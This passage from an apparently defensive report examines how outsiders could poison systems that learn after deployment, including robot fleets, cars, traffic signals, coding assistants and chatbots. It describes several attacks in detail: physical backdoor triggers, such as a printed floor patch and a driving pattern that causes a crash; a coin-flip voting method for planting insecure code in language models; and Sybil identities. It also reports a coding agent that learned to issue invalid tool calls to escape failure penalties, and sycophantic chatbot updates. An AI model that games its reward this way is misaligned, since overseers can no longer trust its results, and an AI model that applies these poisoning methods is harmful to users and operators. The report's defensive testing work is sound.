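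Reversing 30% of the rewards was enough to damage what the system had learned, even though the average reward for reaching the goal was still positive. More concentrated attacks needed fewer reversals. Wrecking some policies took over 1,000 reversals when each reward had a 30% chance of being reversed, fewer than 400 at 70%, and about half that when every reward was reversed. The floor worker who covers the tray camera in the parcel depot has a crude version of this access, since every success then counts as a failure. The grid results suggest that covering the camera for an hour could do more harm than the same number of false failures spread over a week, at least to a system that updates after every attempt.

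A driver has a different sort of access if the car uploads its journeys and the manufacturer trains a policy to imitate its customers. The driver then writes the *action* field of the training record by driving. This requires no change to the software, but it affects only that car's records.

### Which systems learn after release

Robots increasingly train on data collected while they work. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, described robots that pack real orders every day in customers' warehouses. When the model makes a mistake, a person steps in, and these interventions provide data for the next version. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a training method for this cycle, in which engineers deploy a model, collect its attempts and people's corrections, and train on this data.

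Other systems update within hours. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to train one shared policy on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea. The reward was 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The robots sent their finished episodes to a central learner, which sent back a new policy every 50 training steps. A four-hour run produced about 60 robot-hours of data, and the average score across the tasks reached 0.95.

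*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest fleet of this kind, in which up to 96 robots shared what they learned. The success rate on one task, packaging a phone, rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in tests on two robots that had collected none of the training data.

Although these systems learn during deployment, people supervise them closely. In both fleets, people decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The 96 robots also had operators who reset the workspace between attempts, and the 16 had operators who could take over. An operator can therefore set the reward, and one who takes over also supplies actions. An outsider can't do either directly, but can cause a failure that the operator then labels correctly, or create a situation in which the operator feels obliged to step in. Few outsiders would get near a developer's own fleet. The warehouse robots are more exposed, because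 other firms' staff and goods surround them.

Cars mostly learn in batches rather than continuously. According to Demontis and colleagues, manufacturers may periodically update the policies of cars already on the road, and training on previously collected data avoids the danger of letting a car experiment in traffic. The car's policy doesn't change between updates, so a reviewer needs to know which drives the manufacturer uploads, who labels them and how it chooses among them.

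### How selection treats a staged event

Many events leave no training record. In the 96-robot system, a robot sends an episode to the central store only after the episode has ended and an operator has labelled it. If the robot loses power or its network connection, the system discards the unfinished episode. An outsider who unplugs a robot would take up some of the firm's time but add no training data.

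In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a completed failure affects training indirectly, without the learner ever imitating the failed attempt. The learner takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the failure and searches the successful attempts for passages with similar camera images and joint positions. It then trains more often on the closest matches, typically ten.

Suppose every passage starts with a weight of 1, and three similar failures each pick out the same passage. Ignoring the method's gradual decay, that passage's weight can rise to 4, so the learner draws it four times as often as a passage that no failure picked out. The increase doesn't depend on how close the match is, so a failure staged with a strange object boosts the ten nearest passages even if none of them looks much like it.

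This favours rare events, but it gives an outsider influence that is hard to exploit. Someone who causes failures can affect which successful behaviour the robots practise, but can't make them copy the failures. To teach the robots a bad action, the outsider would need it to occur in an episode that the operator labels as a success. For example, an object left on a table might make a robot take a clumsy detour but still finish the job, and the learner could then copy the detour.

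In *Learning while Deploying*, by contrast, Wang and colleagues train a network to estimate the value of actions from both failed and successful attempts, so a staged failure directly lowers the estimated value of the actions that came before it. The system also stores an operator's corrections as ordinary training records and rewards them according to how the episode ends. If operators repeatedly have to reach around an obstacle and the task still succeeds, the robots can learn to reach around it too.

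Some systems also check the result of training. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ROBO-COP, which chooses training examples from its own runs. It retrains the policy only when these examples can address recurring failures, and adopts the new policy only if the trained skills have improved. A single staged failure probably wouldn't start a round of training, and an attack that just made the robot worse at the trained skill would fail the check. A change that appeared only in other situations might pass, because the check covers the skills the update was meant to improve.

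### A roadside object seen by five cars

Suppose a manufacturer has 500,000 cars on the road, each driven for an hour a day. In a month they log 15 million hours. One evening, somebody stands an inflatable figure beside a road, and five of the cars each have it in view for ten seconds. Those 50 seconds make up about one part in a billion of the month's driving.

If the manufacturer trains on a random one in 1,000 of its ten-second clips, the chance that any of the five clips is included is about 0.5%.

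If the cars instead upload only clips of hard braking, which happens once in every 100 hours, they produce 150,000 clips a month. If all five drivers brake for the figure, their clips make up 0.003% of the uploads, which is still small but is 36,000 times their share of the raw driving.

Engineers might then search the selection for human-like figures at the roadside and find 195 others. The five staged clips would make up 2.5% of the 200 relevant examples. In the earlier budget for two actions, an outsider had to lower one action's average reward by 0.3. If each staged clip changes the reward for driving past such a figure from 1 to 0, five clips in 200 lower the average by only 0.025. To reach 0.3, the outsider would need about 84 staged clips alongside the 195 genuine ones, which would take 17 evenings at five cars an evening.

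A busier road would shorten this considerably. But if the manufacturer keeps only one clip from each place, 17 evenings at the same spot contribute no more than one evening would. And if a person correctly labels the figure as an inflatable, the clips may help the cars ignore such figures, which is presumably the opposite of what the outsider wanted.

A system that learns at a single site dilutes spoiled data far less than one that learns from a fleet. Each robot in the phone-packaging task produced a labelled episode about every four minutes, so the fleet of 96 produced roughly 1,440 an hour. Someone who spoiled five episodes in an hour would affect about 0.35% of that hour's data. At a firm with one such robot, which would produce 15 episodes an hour, the same five would be a third of the data.

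Spoiling a third of the episodes is enough to reverse the preference in the two-action example if the robot used the same action in all 15 episodes and learned from that hour alone. Older data would reduce the effect. *Learning while Deploying*, for instance, mixes new episodes with demonstrations and earlier runs. If half of every training batch came from older data, the spoiled episodes would make up a sixth of the batch instead of a third.

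The single site is easier to influence, partly because the outsider gets quicker feedback. The robot may behave differently within the hour. But the site is also easier to watch. Five failures in 15 attempts are hard to miss, and the person labelling them may be standing next to the robot, whereas nobody is likely to connect five cars on the road that braked for the same figure.

### Printed triggers on a TurtleBot3

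The TurtleBot3 study, from January 2026, tested whether a printed patch on the floor could set off a backdoor in a real robot. The robot had to reach a goal in a room with fixed obstacles. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight on towards an obstacle when the patch was in its view.

A trigger that works in a simulator may fail in the real world. The patch appears in the camera image at different angles and in different light, and the laser readings that the policy receives with the image also vary. The researchers therefore trained an image generator to produce many versions of the patch, and randomly varied their size, angle, brightness and contrast. The policy learned to respond to all these versions, and the researchers printed one for the test.

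They compared this attack, called DGBA, with three older ones on policies trained with PPO and with TRPO, a related method.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch, PPO | Attack success rate, PPO | Reached the goal without the patch, TRPO | Attack success rate, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
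| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% in all six of its original simulated tasks, but only 21.3% and 11.9% here. The gap is a good reason not to assume that simulated success rates will hold on hardware, although the older attacks weren't designed for this robot. DGBA depended on the variety of its patches. With a single fixed patch, its success rate with PPO fell to 43.4%, and without the random changes in appearance it fell to 56.7%.

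Once a robot has the backdoor, a visitor can trigger it just by putting a printed patch on the robot's route, where the camera will see it. The visitor needs no computer access, and the patch covers less than 4% of the camera image.

Planting the backdoor required control of the training code, because the method pushes the policy directly towards the attacker's commands. The researchers worked in a simulator and added the patch to the 5% of steps with the most influence on learning. Choosing those steps also required reading the learner's internal estimates. The process took four to five hours on one graphics card. In practice, whoever trains or supplies the policy has that kind of access.

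A visitor using only a paper patch could not easily achieve the same thing, even if the robot were still learning. The study's settings imply roughly 20,000 altered steps, about 100 in each of 200 rounds. The visitor would have to show the patch about that many times and also make the robot's ordinary reward depend on its response, for instance by blocking its way whenever it didn't turn. Learning from reward would probably take more steps than direct training did.

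Unlike the Daze demonstrations, the TurtleBot3 study measured success rates on hardware, but only for one kind of robot, indoors, on one navigation task.

### A backdoor that another driver can set off

A trigger can also be a movement. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used the movement of the car in front to target a self-driving car whose policy smooths out traffic jams. Human drivers tend to brake too hard when the car ahead slows down, which can send waves of stopping and starting through a line of traffic. A single car that keeps a steady speed can calm these waves.

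The simulated traffic drove around a circular track 230 metres long. The policy observed its own car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. A trigger was a particular combination of these three numbers, chosen from values that ordinary traffic could produce. Triggers are therefore hard to find by looking for odd inputs, because each number is normal and the combination is more or less normal too.

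In one attack, the backdoor made the self-driving car brake and later speed up again, which restarted the traffic waves. In the other, it made the car crash into the attacker's car so that the attacker could claim on the insurance. In one run of this second attack, the self-driving car was travelling at about 4 metres per second, 2.2 metres behind the attacker, who slowed to about 2.2 metres per second. The backdoored policy made the self-driving car accelerate, and it hit the attacker's car a second later. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions.

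When the attacker drove the same way in front of a clean policy, that policy braked hard and avoided the crash, so the driving alone wasn't enough to cause a crash. Without a trigger, the two policies were almost indistinguishable, with average total rewards of 468.2 for the backdoored one and 469.2 for the clean one.

The access assumptions therefore resemble those of the TurtleBot3 study. The attacker obtains the genuine training data, adds examples that pair the trigger with the bad action, retrains the policy and gives it to the user. Anyone who knows the trigger can then produce it with an ordinary car and some careful driving. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a driver could plant the behaviour from the road by repeatedly braking in front of a car that was still learning.

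More recent work, including the TurtleBot3 and Daze experiments, has moved the physical part of this idea from simulation to real robots. The training part has changed less, and in each case the attacker still supplies the policy or the simulator. The person on the road or in the corridor only triggers behavior the policy has already learned.

### Traffic signals that rely on vehicles' reports

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading about ten times a second. Some traffic signals use these messages to decide which road gets a green light and for how long. An attacker can therefore affect a signal by sending a false message, without opening the signal's control cabinet.

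The most detailed test of this used a controller that doesn't learn. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) simulated a four-way junction run by I-SIG, which recalculates the best signal timings from the vehicles it can detect. The attacker has altered the communication unit in their own car, which must be within radio range (300 metres in the simulation) but doesn't need to be on the road. The car's messages carry valid digital certificates, so checking the sender's identity will not stop them.

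The attacker doesn't know how the controller works but can learn to predict its decisions, because the vehicles' messages and the signal's timings are both broadcast publicly. The researchers trained a simple model on 30 hours of simulated traffic, during which the controller made 2,206 timing decisions. The model was accurate enough that total delay rose by only 1.5% when it ran the junction in place of the controller.

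The attacker then used this model to choose which false vehicles to report. Reporting one false vehicle at each timing decision raised total delay by 19%, and reporting up to ten raised it by 23%. The attacker could not cause a collision this way, because separate safety hardware prevents conflicting lights from turning green together.

An attacker can also use many false identities at once, which is called a *Sybil* attack. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) considers one that feeds false vehicles to several junctions at the same time. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (2017) had already proposed detecting such vehicles by looking for impossible overtaking and for cars that don't react to the lights, and by asking neighbouring vehicles to confirm a reported position. A combination of checks worked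 in simulation, but the researchers called for tests with more realistic driving.

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied the same question for signals trained by reinforcement learning. In their simulation, a small group of drivers cheats to shorten its journeys. Each car learns by trial and error how many vehicles it should pretend to be to get through fastest. The group's members saved significant time, but the benefit shrank as the group grew, presumably because more cars were competing for the same green lights.

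Qu and colleagues trained the traffic signals beforehand and kept their policies fixed, so only the cheating cars learned during the experiment. It therefore shows deception, not poisoning, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. It also shows that drivers can find useful lies without knowing the signals' policies, if they can practise against them many times and share information.

If the signals kept learning, the effect of an attack would depend on where their reward comes from. Suppose a signal learns to minimise the number of vehicles that report waiting. If four real cars are queuing on a side road and an attacker adds ten false ones, the signal counts 14 and gives the side road a green light, while real drivers on the main road wait.

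If the false reports then show the cars driving away, the system trains on a record of a green light clearing a queue of 14, which is accurate for real queues of that length. Drivers on the main road have lost time, but the attack may have little lasting effect once the false reports stop.

If the false cars instead report that they are still waiting, the record shows that the green light cleared only four of 14 cars. After enough such records, the signal will undervalue green lights for long queues on the side road, even when the queues are real. The attacker would be poisoning the training through ordinary messages, without access to the machine that trains the signal.

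Measuring the reward with a sensor in the road would prevent the false cars from changing it directly. But the sensor would count four departures while the vehicles' messages reported 14 cars, so the signal could still learn that long reported queues aren't worth serving. The operator could at least see that the two measurements disagree and leave those records out of training.

All of this has less experimental support than deception does. Huang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues show that false reports can reach a controller and change its decisions, using means available to a single determined driver or a small group. Their results don't establish how many false reports it would take to change a policy retrained on months of mostly genuine traffic data.

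### Vehicles that upload changes to a model

In *federated learning*, each vehicle trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and uploads the resulting changes, which a server combines. This protects drivers' privacy because the operator never collects the raw data, but it moves part of the training onto machines that outsiders own. Someone who has altered their own car's software can upload any change they like, which is a more direct way to influence the model than staging events for the car's cameras.

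The server usually picks a few vehicles at random in each round. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) points out that a vehicle posing as many can raise its chance of selection. If the server picks 10 of 1,000 vehicles, each has a 1% chance of selection. If one car invents 20 more identities, the chance that the server picks at least one of its 21 rises to about 19%. Several false identities picked in the same round could also send matching changes. When training has nearly finished and honest vehicles are sending only small corrections, those matching changes might be enough to replace the shared model.

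Digital certificates make extra identities harder to obtain, but Qu and colleagues assume that a car in a colluding group might carry several valid certificates. A certificate also confirms who sent a change, but not that the change came from real driving.

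## Systems that learn from their users' feedback

Outsiders have to stage an event or fool a sensor to influence the reward of a robot or a car. Operators of chatbots, coding assistants and recommendation services often collect the reward from outsiders on purpose, as ratings, clicks, purchases, accepted suggestions or time spent. Anyone with an ordinary account can then write part of the training record. The user writes the prompt, which is part of the observation, and supplies the reaction that becomes the reward. The model still chooses the action, although the prompt can steer it.

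How much one reaction counts depends on what the operator does with it, and practice varies a great deal.

### Coding assistants that train on live responses

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its code-completion model, Tab, on whether users accept its suggestions. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

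0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if it expects users to accept it more than a quarter of the time.

We can use this formula to calculate what share of false responses would change what the model shows. Suppose honest users accept a suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should learn not to show it. If a share x of the responses comes from people who always accept, the acceptance rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8x, which passes 25% once x is above 6.25%. Suppressing a useful suggestion can take a larger share. If honest users accept it 30% of the time, attackers who always reject it have to supply over a sixth of the responses.

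Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Each update therefore covers 25 to 33 million requests. A small group could not supply 6% of those, but it needs only 6% of the responses in the situation it is targeting. If suggestions for an obscure programming library receive 1,000 responses in two hours, 63 false acceptances would be enough under the simplified reward, though Cursor's real reward is more complicated. The model would also have to offer the bad suggestion before the group could accept it, and the group would probably have to keep accepting it over many updates.

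Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions before release. The rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches, which limits any one user's influence. However, an attacker can try a new version on the same day and adjust, which gives them some of the benefits of adaptive reward poisoning.

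Composer also learned to exploit a rule about which examples counted. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. A filter meant to clean the data had changed what the system learned without any attack, so a reviewer should look at discarded examples.

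The software that reports a user's response may run on the user's own computer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. Its editor plug-in reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds, and as rejected otherwise. Anyone can alter their own copy of an open-source plug-in to send false reports, so the operator shouldn't assume that each report reflects what the user did.

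Some developers don't use users' live reactions as the reward. GitHub applies reinforcement learning to the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant, but a grader scores them against criteria that GitHub sets. Sanderson and colleagues note that when fixed rules compute the reward, training uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could falsify. An attacker can still influence training if the developer lets untrusted computers generate the answers.

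### Reactions to chatbots

Chatbot users rarely rate anything, which makes each rating more influential. Users of Meta AI could attach a heart (a "Love reaction") to an answer, and about 0.1% of messages received one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for the chatbot. They raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, which made a message with a heart about 110 times as likely to be included as a message without one.

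In live tests, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the Love reward had a weight of 0.1, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Raising the Love weight to 0.3 increased the gain to 28%, but the chatbot also began to end conversations needlessly. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction. After training with the higher weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

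This accident gives a rough idea of how much false feedback might matter. When only one message in 1,000 gets a heart, an attacker could double the rate for messages with a particular feature by adding one heart per 1,000 such messages. If the feature appears in 100,000 messages, that is 100 hearts. An attacker could need many more, because goodbyes tend to be warm and the model was already learning to favour warmth. Nobody has tested a feature that an outsider chose.

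Han and colleagues knew that some of the feedback was adversarial, but they did little filtering. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, and removing such examples with a safety classifier barely reduced this bias. They left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward. That may work against dangerous answers, but a safety reward would not obviously penalise a harmless-looking preference for one brand.

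Another team at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. They also trained models to predict users' reactions, but judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team used predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers for the training set.

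The developers generated those candidates from scratch, so a user's vote couldn't directly reinforce the answer the user had seen. They also filtered the conversations, removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3% of the data. The main limits they list don't include a limit per account, which would matter more against a single determined user.

Users could still influence this system through the text of their conversations. In one test, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the model that computed the reward. The average number of emojis in the chatbot's responses still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns. Users can therefore still influence the observations after an operator stops using votes as a reward.

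### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

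This was an accident. It is good evidence that users' votes can help change the behaviour of a major product, but the votes came from a very large number of people, many of whom presumably just liked agreeable answers, so we can't infer that a hundred people voting together could have done the same. It is also uncertain how much the votes contributed, since OpenAI changed other things in the same update and called its explanation an early assessment.

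A reviewer can learn more from the failure of OpenAI's checks. The model did well in offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward signal in training, so they were unlikely to reveal a problem with those ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

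In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be harder for an attacker to fake, because each account would have to look active for weeks. It is also harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

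### Planting false claims with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a model for everybody with only prompts and votes. A user can reward only what the model writes, and a model will rarely write the attacker's false claim unprompted. The researchers therefore told the model to flip a coin and reply with either an ordinary statement or the false one, depending on the result. The attacker then votes for the false statement and against the ordinary one.

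It helps the attacker if the model is equally likely to give each reply, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears, and reinforcing one that the model always gives changes little. When the researchers tried such prompts, the false statement appeared 68% of the time with Zephyr-7B and 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B, two small open models, and 43% with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.

In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples and took the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They trained Zephyr with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They then asked the model questions without the coin-flip instruction.

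| Planted content | Chosen in a two-option question | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal called a "wag" | 5% before, 65% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | No lasting effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so an operator who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

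The open-ended results matter most, because people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. For the wag and the false news, even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had no lasting effect on these answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared 16% of the time. Insecure code was far easier to plant, presumably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more frequent. Hillel and colleagues conclude that votes can durably change a model's knowledge. That seems too strong for facts, but their results do support a warning about the code a model writes.

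The training method mattered too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers report an effect of 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is much weaker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects with DPO. Poisoning 10% of the preference pairs to plant a negative opinion of AI had a success rate of 30% for one model and 7% for another, even though that attacker could tamper with whole pairs of answers.

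Large amounts of honest feedback may protect a system less than expected. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of two-option questions. They suggest that the ordinary examples had little effect because they covered other subjects. Souly and colleagues likewise found that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share. On a popular service, though, many honest users would also ask about the stock market and vote for accurate answers, and the experiment had little or no such competing feedback.

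The researchers trained the models offline rather than on a live product, using examples they assembled from prepared statements and votes they assigned themselves. They didn't need to create accounts, get past spam detection or hope that an operator would select their votes. The near-duplicate removal that Nie and colleagues describe could easily catch two hundred coin-flip prompts on one subject. Varying the wording didn't weaken the attack, but nobody has tested whether this would get the prompts past such a filter.

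### Recommendations

Recommender systems choose which products, videos or posts to show each person. Han and colleagues note that these systems were learning from clicks, views and likes long before chatbots did. Sellers have an obvious motive to interfere, and the number of false clicks they need depends on how much honest feedback an item already has.

Suppose a shop ranks items by the share of viewers who click on them. A new item has 200 views and 6 clicks, a rate of 3%, and needs more than 5% to reach the front page. Five fake views, each with a click, would raise it to 11 clicks in 205 views, or 5.4%. An established item with 100,000 views and 5,000 clicks would need about 1,064 such views to rise from 5% to 6%.

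Honest viewers then see the item on the front page, and their behavior may correct the error. If 1,000 of them see the new item and 3% click, its rate falls to 3.4%. The seller has to keep adding clicks or hope the prominent position attracts enough real ones.

Burying a competitor's new item could have a longer effect. If it has 200 views and 12 clicks, 41 false views without a click would push its click rate below 5%. Few honest viewers see the item once it leaves the front page, so its click rate recovers slowly, if at all. An operator can reduce this problem by occasionally showing low-ranked items. Real recommenders also consider who clicked and what similar people liked, so these sums show which items are most exposed but can't predict how many clicks an attack would take.

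### How much Microsoft's Tay learned

People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, as a system that its users corrupted. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline. CNN (2016) reported that Tay learned new language from its conversations, but also that it would repeat anything if a user first told it to "repeat after me".

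That command explains much of what happened. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* cites The Verge's search of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, which found that many of the nastiest were just copies of what users had written, which a program can produce on command without learning anything.

Other offensive tweets had no such prompt. Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that many of these nearly repeated text written before the launch, so the fault lay in the original training data. Smerity adds that Tay may not have updated while online. A 2016 post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space describes one tweet that nobody had dictated as a fairly typical machine-generated sentence drawing on a large body of text. Both writers worked from the tweets, without access to Tay's design. Microsoft's description, a "coordinated attack", would fit either copying or learning. None of these accounts establishes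 that users changed Tay's policy, so Tay is a poor example of poisoning.

### What an account provides that other access does not

Unlike most traders and pedestrians, a chatbot user can deliberately reward or punish the learner from anywhere. The user can also write a prompt that creates the situation the feedback will apply to.

The cost of an attack depends mainly on how many votes the operator accepts from each account. If an attack needs 200 votes, as in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, one account is enough when the operator counts every vote. If the operator counts at most five votes per account on similar prompts, the attacker needs 40 accounts, which cost $800 if each requires a $20 subscription. With a limit of one vote, the cost rises to $4,000, about the same as the estimated trading losses for 150 price pushes in a thinly traded stock. The trader's pushes would reach every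 system that learns from that price, whereas an operator might discard all 200 votes as near-duplicates.

Identity checks make extra accounts more expensive, but they don't stop real people from agreeing to vote the same way. Such a campaign would have genuine accounts, varied wording and normal activity on other subjects. The system's operator would have to distinguish it from a sincere change in what users want, and the sycophancy episode suggests that even sincere votes can be a bad guide to what a model should learn.

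## Testing a deployment and limiting outside influence

To find out what outsiders could teach its system, a firm can have a tester act as an outsider on an isolated copy of the learning loop. In most published attacks, the attacker had more access than a customer or passer-by has, so the success rates of those attacks can't replace such a test.

### Setting up the test

The test copy needs the same reward formula, filters, sampling rules and retraining schedule as the live system. If it trained on every record, for example, it would overstate the influence of someone whose events the live system mostly discards. It should share no storage or network connection with the live system, so that nothing it learns from the tester can reach customers.

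The tester may use only the channels the firm found by tracing. Before the test, the firm writes down what the tester may know, how many attempts they get and how much they may spend. If the firm runs the test once with public information and again after giving the tester the reward formula and retraining schedule, the difference in results shows how much protection depends on keeping those secret.

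The firm also has to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, because a tester who can choose among fifty outcomes afterwards will probably find one that changed by chance. A single exact target is too narrow, because an attacker who can't impose it may still get close. For this reason, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their vulnerability test to sets of similar policies.

The firm should then compare the tester's training runs with several clean runs and with runs that have the same amount of random disturbance. In Miot's market experiment, random orders cut the victim's profit almost as much as carefully designed ones.

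Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measure the cost of an attack as

total change = sum over all steps of |true reward − altered reward|

A test report should give the share of records altered and the size of each change separately, because a total change of 90 could mean 90 changes of 1 or 9,000 changes of 0.01. If the tester causes real events, the "true reward" is an estimate of what the reward would have been without those events.

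### A sample report

Suppose the parcel depot wants to know what a sender could teach its robot arm. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester packs 200 boxes with the weight at one end, so that half of them fall when the robot lifts them, nearly always because it gripped the middle. The tester is trying to make the robot use a slower end grip on ordinary boxes that look the same.

The firm takes its logs from ten ordinary weeks and trains three policies on each week's log. The first is trained on the unchanged log. For the second, the firm replaces 200 of the week's picks with picks of the tester's boxes, made on a spare arm. For the third, it replaces 200 picks with picks of boxes that fall just as often, whichever grip the robot uses. The firm then freezes each policy and counts how often it chooses the end grip on 1,000 ordinary boxes.

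| Week | Untouched log | Tester's boxes | Randomly failing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% | 14% |
| 3 | 11% | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | 14% | 22% | 16% |
| 5 | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| 6 | 13% | 16% | 12% |
| 7 | 10% | 21% | 12% |
| 8 | 16% | 25% | 15% |
| 9 | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 13% |
| Average | 13.5% | 21.0% | 13.8% |

If the firm had compared only the untouched run from week 5 with the tester's run from week 6, it would have seen a fall from 18% to 16% and wrongly concluded that the attack had failed.

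Comparing runs from the same week removes much of this variation. The tester's figure is higher in all ten weeks, which would happen about once in 1,024 tests if the boxes had no effect. The average rise is 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 5.9 to 9.1). The randomly failing boxes raised the figure in five weeks and lowered it in five, so extra failures alone don't explain the result.

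According to the report, the tester's boxes accounted for 116 of 40,000 training records, or 0.29%, but 23% of the 500 records that showed boxes of this kind. About 90 picks failed that would otherwise have succeeded, and each of these failures changed a reward by 1. The robot's overall success rate fell from 95.2% to 95.1%, well within the normal variation between weeks. Its use of the end grip returned to normal after four more weeks of training on clean logs.

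The effect is real but hardly matters. If 2,000 such boxes pass through each week and the end grip takes two seconds longer, the depot loses about five minutes. The same shift would be serious if the robot had learned to prefer a grip that could injure someone.

If the test had found no difference, the firm would know only that this tester failed with this budget. It could use the confidence interval to see how large an effect the test could have missed.

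### Why a normal training curve is weak evidence

A training curve plots average reward over time. The average covers every situation the learner meets, so a change in one rare situation barely shows, as with the depot's success rate. The curve may even rise if an outsider rewards the behaviour they want.

Backdoors are particularly hard to detect this way because attackers design them not to affect ordinary performance. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained two policies, one clean and one with a backdoor, to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both succeeded about 95% of the time.

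The practice-opponent attack by Liu and colleagues barely affected one Pong learner's ordinary play when triggers were rare. More frequent triggers lowered its average score during training from 19.4 without an attack to 15.8 with a 3% chance of a trigger at each step, 17.7 with 4% and 12.8 with 5%. The higher score at 4% than at 3% suggests that scores vary considerably between runs by chance, so a developer would need several clean runs to judge whether a low score was unusual.

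### Controls and their costs

| Control | Access it removes | Access it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range checks and clipping of rewards | Writing extreme rewards | Causing ordinary successes and failures | Clipping loses information about rare but genuine extremes |
| Dropping inputs that outsiders control | Influence through those inputs | Influence through the reward and the remaining inputs | The policy may need the information |
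| Limits per source | Repetition by one account, sender or place | Many identities, or many people acting together | Large honest sources count for less |
| Delayed and reviewed updates | Quick feedback on what worked | Slow influence that looks normal | Slower adaptation, and staff time |
| Trusted reference data | Influence over the standard that the firm tests against | Influence over the training data | Supervised collection, repeated as conditions change |
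| Records of data origin | The ability to contribute untraceably | The ability to contribute | Storage and privacy |
| Simulator code review | Hidden changes by the supplier | Changes that pass for normal features | Expert time, and access to the code |
| Rollback | The lasting effect of influence that the firm has detected | Influence older than the oldest saved version | Loss of everything useful learned since |

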